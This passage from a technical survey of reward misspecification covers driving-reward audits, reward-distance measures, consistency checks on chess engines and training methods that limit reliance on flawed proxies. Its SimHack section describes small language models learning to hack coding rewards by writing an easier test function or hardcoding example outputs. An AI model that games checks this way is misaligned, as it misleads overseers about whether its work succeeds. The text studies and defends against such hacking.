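People often can't write down what they want but can easily say which of two outcomes is worse. Knox and colleagues use such judgements in their sanity checks, which they applied to the rewards in 19 publications on autonomous driving, ten of them in detail. Four of the checks look for definite faults:

1. The reward includes shaping that may change the best policy.
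2. It ranks two trips in the opposite order from people.
3. It tolerates too much or too little risk.
4. It encourages a loophole that a trained policy has learned to use.

The other four give only warnings: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. One penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 came from publications studied in detail, and none of those eight publications separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

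Knox and colleagues tested how reward functions rank trips by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. The researchers could calculate the total for both trips under nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score.

The test of risk finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. If *p* is the probability of completing the trip, this point satisfies

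G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where *G* is the total reward for a trip. Suppose a reward gives 1 for each kilometre, 10 for arriving and −100 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, success is worth 20, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked is worth 0. Solving for *p* gives 95/115, or 0.826, which is 4.75 successful trips for every crash. Since the trip that ends in a crash covers another half of the distance, the car drives (4.75 + 0.5) × 10 = 52.5 kilometres per collision.

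Under this reward, driving is worthwhile for any car that crashes less than once every 52.5 kilometres. To raise that distance to 500,000 kilometres, the designer would need a collision penalty of about a million. The penalty of 100 looked severe, but the calculation shows that it is about 10,000 times too small.

These numbers are invented, but the published rewards had the same fault. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, according to Knox and colleagues' rough estimates from US accident data. Under even the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would have counted as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

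If the penalty for crashing is large, an untrained agent that crashes constantly may learn never to move. Researchers may have kept their penalties low to avoid this, but the rewards they published still permitted far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value during training.

A designer can do the audit by hand, without a training run, but it doesn't show what a trained car will do. A reward that ranks crashing above parking may still rank a safe arrival above both, in which case a learner that finds a safe way to drive will earn more by using it. The low crash penalty matters when the car must trade safety for something else that earns reward, such as speed.

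The check for loopholes does require a trained policy. An engineer who sees strange behaviour on a trip can calculate the reward for that trip, then for the same trip without the strange behaviour. If the trip with the strange behaviour earns more, the reward probably encourages that behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards and suspect that designers had already tuned them away. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until they liked the resulting behaviour. A reward tuned this way may fail with a longer training run or a different learning method.

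### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A few sample runs can miss a rare case, so it would help to compare two rewards across all situations. Training a policy on each reward and watching the results can also miss differences between them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

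Their distance, called EPIC, compares the rewards directly. It first removes any potential-based shaping, which makes no difference to the best policy, by replacing each reward *R* with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where *S*, *A* and *S*′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If someone adds shaping with potential Φ, the terms with Φ(*s*) and Φ(*s*′) in the average cancel those in the first *R*, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen spread of cases, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

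D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The result is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for the proxy loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

of true return, where ‖*R*‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. *K* is a number large enough that neither the proxy's best policy nor the true reward's ever meets a case more than *K* times as often as the coverage distribution does.

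Rare configurations make *K* large. The proxy in the running example is wrong in one case in a thousand and has a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward. If removing the shaping leaves that correlation about the same, the distance is only 0.03. But the best policy for that proxy spends all its time in the over-rewarded cases, so *K* is at least 1,000 and the bound is too loose to rule anything out. A coverage distribution with more of the rare cases would lower *K* and raise the distance, but to choose one, the designer has to know about those cases or sample very broadly.

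The EPIC distance ignores how the environment works, so it can still apply if the environment changes. This also means it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because their training data contained none of them.

*STARC* (2023) proves a further weakness, that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound". A sound distance limits the loss as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. EPIC's bound instead depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when the policy has little influence on the return. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome gives every policy the same average return as a reward of 2 for one outcome and 0 for the other, but the EPIC distance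 between the two reward functions can be large.

The STARC distances take the environment into account and remove such differences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes one that scales both adjusted rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is near 0 if the rewards rank policies almost identically and near 1 if they rank them in nearly opposite order. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so a large distance guarantees that some policy change would improve the proxy and do real harm.

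Both distances need a reference reward. The obvious reference for a proxy is the true objective, but often nobody can write that down. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. An engineer can instead compare a simple proxy with a more careful one that takes more work. The simple proxy's distance to the true objective is then at most its distance to the careful proxy plus the careful proxy's distance to the true objective. Someone still has to estimate that last distance. If both proxies make the same mistake on the same rare case, comparing them won't reveal it.

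### Searching for failures

A program can search for failing cases that nobody has thought of. The adversaries trained against KataGo found the cyclic attack this way, although nobody had suspected that large rings were a problem. Failures were easy to recognise because the rules of Go determine who has won. They are harder to recognise in the many other systems where nobody knows the right answer to each question.

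*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this difficulty by looking for answers that can't all be right. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

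They tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero with four rules:

- Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no right to castle should not change its evaluation.
- Swapping the two players' positions should not change it either.
- If a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after it.
- The same holds for the move that the program itself considers best, apart from small differences.

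Leela searched 400 positions to rate each board from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The boards for rotation and reflection were random, and the others came from games between masters.

| Rule | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
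| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were very rare, but some had real consequences. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of best-move failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

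A guided search found more of the serious failures than random testing did. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest contradictions, combined and slightly altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random testing found differences above 0.5 on 0.05% of boards, while three guided runs found them on 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. The guided runs found fewer differences above 0.05, about 9% compared with 15%, so a random sample is still the better way to estimate how often a system is slightly inconsistent.

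Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1, which could still use either its neural network or its hand-written evaluation. They first gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which took about 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million with the hand-written evaluation. They then ran the hand-written version again with only 81,000 positions. The table shows how often evaluations differed by more than 0.25.

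| Rule | Network, 81,000 | Hand-written, 4.1 million | Hand-written, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Swapped players | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Only legal move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotation or reflection | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal playing strength (the first two columns), the hand-written evaluation looks more reliable than the network, mostly because it gets more search. With equal search, it does about as well as the network on two rules and clearly worse on the other two, especially on the random boards without pawns.

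An engineer can run the same kind of check on a proxy before training. Xin's test of answer matchers was one such check, since adding a full stop to an answer can't change whether it is correct. These checks don't need an answer key, but they need a rule that connects several answers, and they miss any mistake that all the answers share. For example, rotating the board won't reveal the error if a network rates every doomed ring as safe.

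Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of serious contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Forecasting when a known loophole takes over

Engineers may have to train with a loophole they know about, because closing it can be difficult or can open another. They then want to know how long they can train before the model exploits it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this from a few small runs. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

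Their dataset contains 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million answers from two small language models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. It covers two loopholes. In one, the instructions mention but don't show the function that will test the program, so the model can write its own easier version and pass. In the other, a program earns full reward if it passes the examples printed in the problem, so the model can write those outputs into the program.

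A model that already hacked more often did not always reach the onset sooner. The onset also depended on the rest of the training recipe (the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem), and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues therefore predict a range of onsets for each recipe.

Their simulator contains no language model. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack, or something else. It expresses the first two as scores relative to the third, so the score for hacking is

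log(p_hack / p_other) at the start + Δ,

where the offset Δ begins at 0 and records the effect of training. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. Draw answers to the scheduled problems at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Calculate each answer's advantage over the others for the same problem, much as Group Relative Policy Optimization does.
3. Combine the advantages of the correct and hacking answers into two numbers for every problem and behaviour, a multiplier *A* and an addition *b*.
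4. Change each offset to (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb, where η is the learning rate, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The multiplier strengthens or weakens a change that training has already made. The addition can start a new change, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns from the small runs how strongly each problem affects the rest. The full version also smooths the updates over several steps.

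An invented example shows why hacking can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose 1% of answers to a problem are hacks at first, the score for correct answers doesn't change, and η*A* = 0.1 and η*b* = 0.5 at every step. The offset for hacking is 0.5 after one step, 1.66 after three and 4.74 after seven. The share of hacks rises from 1% to 1.6%, then 5%, then 54%. Someone who checked after three steps would see only a minor problem, even though hacks would make up more than half of the answers four steps later.

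Deng and colleagues tested the simulator on the loophole with the hidden test function. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the onset for eight recipes on the larger one, and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
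| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the recipes came out in exactly the right order. The simulator did better than five real runs of the recipe, probably because the median of five runs is noisy, while the simulator can easily produce 100. Both methods had zero error for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, perhaps because hacking never took over within the allotted time, in which case the onset counts as the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

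The ten small runs took about 133 hours on one graphics processor, less time than three runs of the larger model. Simulating another training recipe then takes almost no compute, so engineers can compare many before choosing one. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four new orders for the problems. In real training, hacking set in 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with the easiest problems, which is common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Generating more answers per problem also led to earlier hacking, since it gives the model more chances to produce a rare hack.

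These results come from two loopholes and two small models of the same family, and the main test used only one loophole. The new recipes also drew on the same pool of problems as the small runs. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on much larger models or on tasks where hacks take many forms.

The simulator also depends on a detector that labels each answer as a hack or not. The checker's marks can't be used as labels because a successful hack earns full reward. Deng and colleagues could label the answers because they already knew both loopholes and had complete tests that the loopholes bypassed. An engineer who didn't know that a model could replace the test function couldn't label those hacks, and the simulator would count them as ordinary wrong answers.

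## Training methods that distrust the proxy outside familiar cases

Engineers who can't find a proxy's flaws in advance can still train on it if they limit how much the system relies on it in cases nobody has checked. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they identify familiar cases.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so neither her reward nor her test environments include any. If the robot later encounters lava, nothing in the reward makes it avoid it.

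Their solution is to treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants in the environments she had in mind. Each reward is a weighted sum *w* · φ(ξ) of the features of a route ξ, such as its number of steps and grass squares. Write *w*\* for the true weights, *w̃* for the weights Alice wrote and *M̃* for her design environment. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in that environment:

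P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\* · φ(ξ) ] ).

The average is over the routes a robot would take in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*, and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose Alice can choose between two rewards. One avoids grass and produces a 12-step route with no grass, while the other ignores grass and produces an 8-step route that crosses six grass squares. If the true reward is −1 per step and another −2 per grass square, the routes are worth −12 and −20, and with β = 0.5 Alice would choose the grass-avoiding reward with probability 0.98. If grass doesn't affect the true reward, the routes are worth −12 and −8, and that probability falls to 0.12. A robot that considered both cases equally likely before receiving the grass-avoiding reward would then be 89% sure that Alice dislikes grass.

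Neither route contains lava, so Alice's choice is equally likely whether the true reward heavily penalises lava or ignores it. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

The robot then plans cautiously over the remaining possibilities. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for the whole route. The version for each state is more pessimistic because its worst case can be based on a different possible true reward at every step. If a lava square might carry a penalty of anything from 0 to 50, and crossing it would save four steps with a penalty of 1 each, the worst case is a net loss of 46, so the robot goes round.

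Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a robot with two sensors whose readings always matched for the target in the design environment. The written reward used only one of them. In a new environment, the sensors gave conflicting readings on some squares, and a robot that optimised the reward as written went to those squares. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the cautious robot had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings, but it still avoided lava. All of these experiments used small grid worlds.

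Exact inference takes a lot of computation because it compares Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use an approximation. The robot works out how it would behave in the design environment under Alice's reward, then infers the true reward as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that the written reward, the alternatives Alice could have chosen, the robot's planning method and the design environment are all known.

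### Penalising unfamiliar visits

Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, to define what is familiar. Training maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for visiting cases that the base policy seldom visits:

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀), with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²).

As before, *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy π₀, and σ̃ is the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy with a higher penalised score than the base policy also earns more true reward, as long as it visits only cases that the base policy sometimes visits.

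In the running example, where the proxy scores a few rare failures as successes, λ is about 0.032.

| Policy | Proxy return | Penalty | Penalised score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Skilled, ordinary cases only | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Half its time in overscored cases | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All its time in overscored cases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

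The proxy return ranks the policies from the second row down in exactly the reverse of their true order, and the penalty corrects this. Some incentive to visit the overscored cases remains. The policy with the highest penalised score spends about 0.5% of its time in them, five times the base policy's share, but this lowers its true return by less than 0.005.

Engineers who train language models on learned rewards usually penalise changes in action probabilities. Over many steps, though, small changes in these probabilities can add up to a large change in which states the policy reaches. Suppose a robot can enter a corner that it can never leave. At each step, it enters the corner with probability 0.0001 under the base policy and 0.01 under a new policy. A penalty on action probabilities is small at each step, and zero once the robot is stuck, because both policies then act alike. Yet the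 chance of getting stuck within 100 steps is about 1% under the base policy and 63% under the new one.

Laidlaw and colleagues observed this in their glucose setting, where the proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each dose stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single reply, but they can differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

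Nobody can calculate the density ratio exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it from the output of a second network, called a discriminator, which they train to distinguish the new policy's cases from the base policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with chi-squared penalties throughout.

| Setting | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
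|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.94 | equivalent | not tested |

Penalising visits did better than penalising actions in all four settings where the two differ. It closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic setting. The tomato robot beat the version trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

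Some variants were unreliable. A KL penalty on states visited, ignoring actions, had a median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. An engineer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way, although occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths.

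### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that fits it. Their set 𝓡 contains all rewards that have correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy, with a fixed mean *M* and standard deviation *V*. Training then looks for the policy whose worst return over this set is highest:

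max over π of [ min over R in 𝓡 of J(π, R) ].

The inner problem has an exact solution. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let *z* be the new policy's average on this scale. Its worst possible true return is

M + V · [ r · z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²) ].

Here χ² measures the total shift in the policy's visits, and *z*² measures the part of the shift that raises the proxy. Every reward in the set has to correlate with the proxy, so the worst one can't reverse the benefit of that part, but it gives low rewards to whatever else has changed. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty applies to the whole shift, including the part that raises the proxy.

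In the running example, the worst possible return is 0.80 for the skilled policy that keeps to ordinary cases and 0.40 for the one that spends half its time in overscored cases. Both figures match the policies' true returns.

If the base policy never visits some case, no correlation measured under that policy limits how bad the case might be. The penalty there should therefore be infinite, both in the new method and in Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier one. But Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited such cases, because its discriminator had been trained too little to recognise them. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved the earlier method's worst-case returns, so estimating more accurately how familiar a case is helps even without the new objective.

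Liu and colleagues compared their method with the penalty in the same five settings. Their method had higher worst-case returns, and they described its true rewards as competitive. The worst-case result is partly expected, because their method trains to maximize worst-case return. In a fairer test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic settings. Their method had a higher average return and lower variance than the penalty over a wide range of levels. The averages were closer together when the proxy was only weakly correlated with the true reward.

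A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This rules out bizarre rewards and shows the designer which feature weights would hurt the policy most, which can help in revising the proxy. However, when Liu and colleagues tested it on rewards with features missing from its list, such as commute time in the traffic setting, its advantage shrank, while the general version lost little.

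Both versions need a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This choice matters a great deal, because the penalty relative to the proxy's gain is more than six times as large at 0.3 as at 0.9.

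### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski and colleagues limit how long training continues. They assume that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, in the space of visit counts, is at most θ. Let η*ᵢ* be the visit counts of the policy after step *i*. Training stops at the first step where

[ J(πᵢ₊₁, R̃) − J(πᵢ, R̃) ] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̃‖,

where ‖*R̃*‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy return can rise when no constraint is in the way. At this point the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. Some true reward within the permitted angle would fall if training went further.

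In the earlier two-dimensional example, the proxy was *x* and the true reward was *x* + 2*y*. The angle between them is about 63°, and its sine is 0.89. On the first leg, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance. On the second leg, along the limit towards (3, −2), it gains only 0.71. Because this is below 0.89, training stops at (1, 0), where the true reward is 1, the highest value on the path.

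A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 30° would use a threshold of 0.5 and continue to (3, −2), where the true reward is −1. Allowing for too large an angle can also mean forgoing reward. If the true reward were *x* + 0.5*y*, the second leg would raise it from 1 to 2, but a designer who still allowed for 63° would stop before that gain.

In the artificial worlds described earlier, this rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. In most of those experiments, the true return didn't fall even without the rule, so stopping early could not help. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. In large environments, engineers would also have to estimate the visit counts from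 sample runs, which can take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses disagreement as a sign that a reward is unreliable. Several networks estimate the value μ of each action, and several annotators estimate its reward. The learner then ranks actions by

μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h)),

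where σ_m and σ_h are the standard deviations among the networks and among the annotators, and λ, α and β set how much they count.

The main tests used grids containing traps that give a high proxy reward. On a 10-by-10 grid, a standard learner made about 4,290 visits to traps in its last 100 episodes, and the discounting learner made 274, a 94% reduction. In another comparison on a grid of the same size, the counts were 141 and 10, a similar ratio but much lower counts. The annotators were simulated, and one of them gave erratic rewards only at the traps, so the learner could locate the traps from the annotators' disagreement. In a smaller test, removing the annotators' signal raised the discounting learner's trap visits from about zero to 4, compared with 16 for the standard learner.

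Disagreement between networks is a poor warning sign for many hand-designed proxies. A fixed rule gives the same wrong reward every time, so networks that learn from it tend to agree once they have seen the case often enough. Dividing the estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty also has the wrong effect when the value is negative, because it moves the value closer to zero and makes an uncertain bad action look better.

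### Good behaviour that is unusual

None of these methods can distinguish an unfamiliar mistake from an unfamiliar improvement without further information. Suppose the running example also contains rare cases, just as uncommon as the overscored ones, in which the policy really succeeds. A policy that always reached these cases would have a true return of 1. But it would be just as far from the base policy as one that exploited the flaw, so its penalised score would also be about 0, and training would instead produce a policy worth about 0.8. Similarly, Alice's cautious robot might avoid a new paved path that she would have been happy for it to use.

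The pandemic result may partly reflect this drawback. A policy trained on the true reward did far better than the base policy, but the penalty kept training close to the base policy's behaviour. The proxy also left out political cost, so training may have lacked the information it needed to find better behaviour.

A poor base policy makes the problem worse. The new policy is guaranteed only to be at least as good as the base policy, so the guarantee is weak when the base policy is bad. The penalty also makes it harder for training to move the new policy away from the base policy's bad behavior.

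If the estimate of *r* is wrong, the protection can disappear. To measure the correlation, someone has to judge the true reward on a sample of the base policy's cases. As calculated earlier, even a sample of 1,000 can easily contain none of the overscored cases. The proxy would then look perfect, so the estimate of *r* would be 1, and both Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and Liu and colleagues' would be zero. The penalty is therefore most likely to miss a flaw when it is too rare to appear in the sample. An engineer can guard against this by assuming a lower correlation than the one measured in the sample, though this means more caution everywhere.

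Inverse reward design fails in a similar way if its record of the design environment is wrong. Suppose the record includes a lava field that Alice never tested, and her reward would send the robot straight across it to save four steps. If lava really carried a penalty of 50, a designer with β = 0.5 who had seen this field would be about ten billion times more likely to write a reward that sent the robot round the lava than one that sent it across. The robot would conclude that Alice doesn't mind lava, and would cross it confidently. Setting β too high causes a milder version of the same mistake, because the robot gives too much weight to choices that Alice made carelessly.

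Designers can reduce the performance lost to caution by checking more unusual cases and including them in the base policy, much as KataGo's developers started some training games from positions with rings. If the base policy spent 5% of its time in the second kind of rare case, the penalty for staying in such cases all the time would fall from about 1 to 0.14. The penalised score would be 0.86, higher than the skilled policy that keeps to ordinary cases gets, so training could adopt the better behaviour. But someone has to find those cases first and confirm that the proxy scores them correctly.
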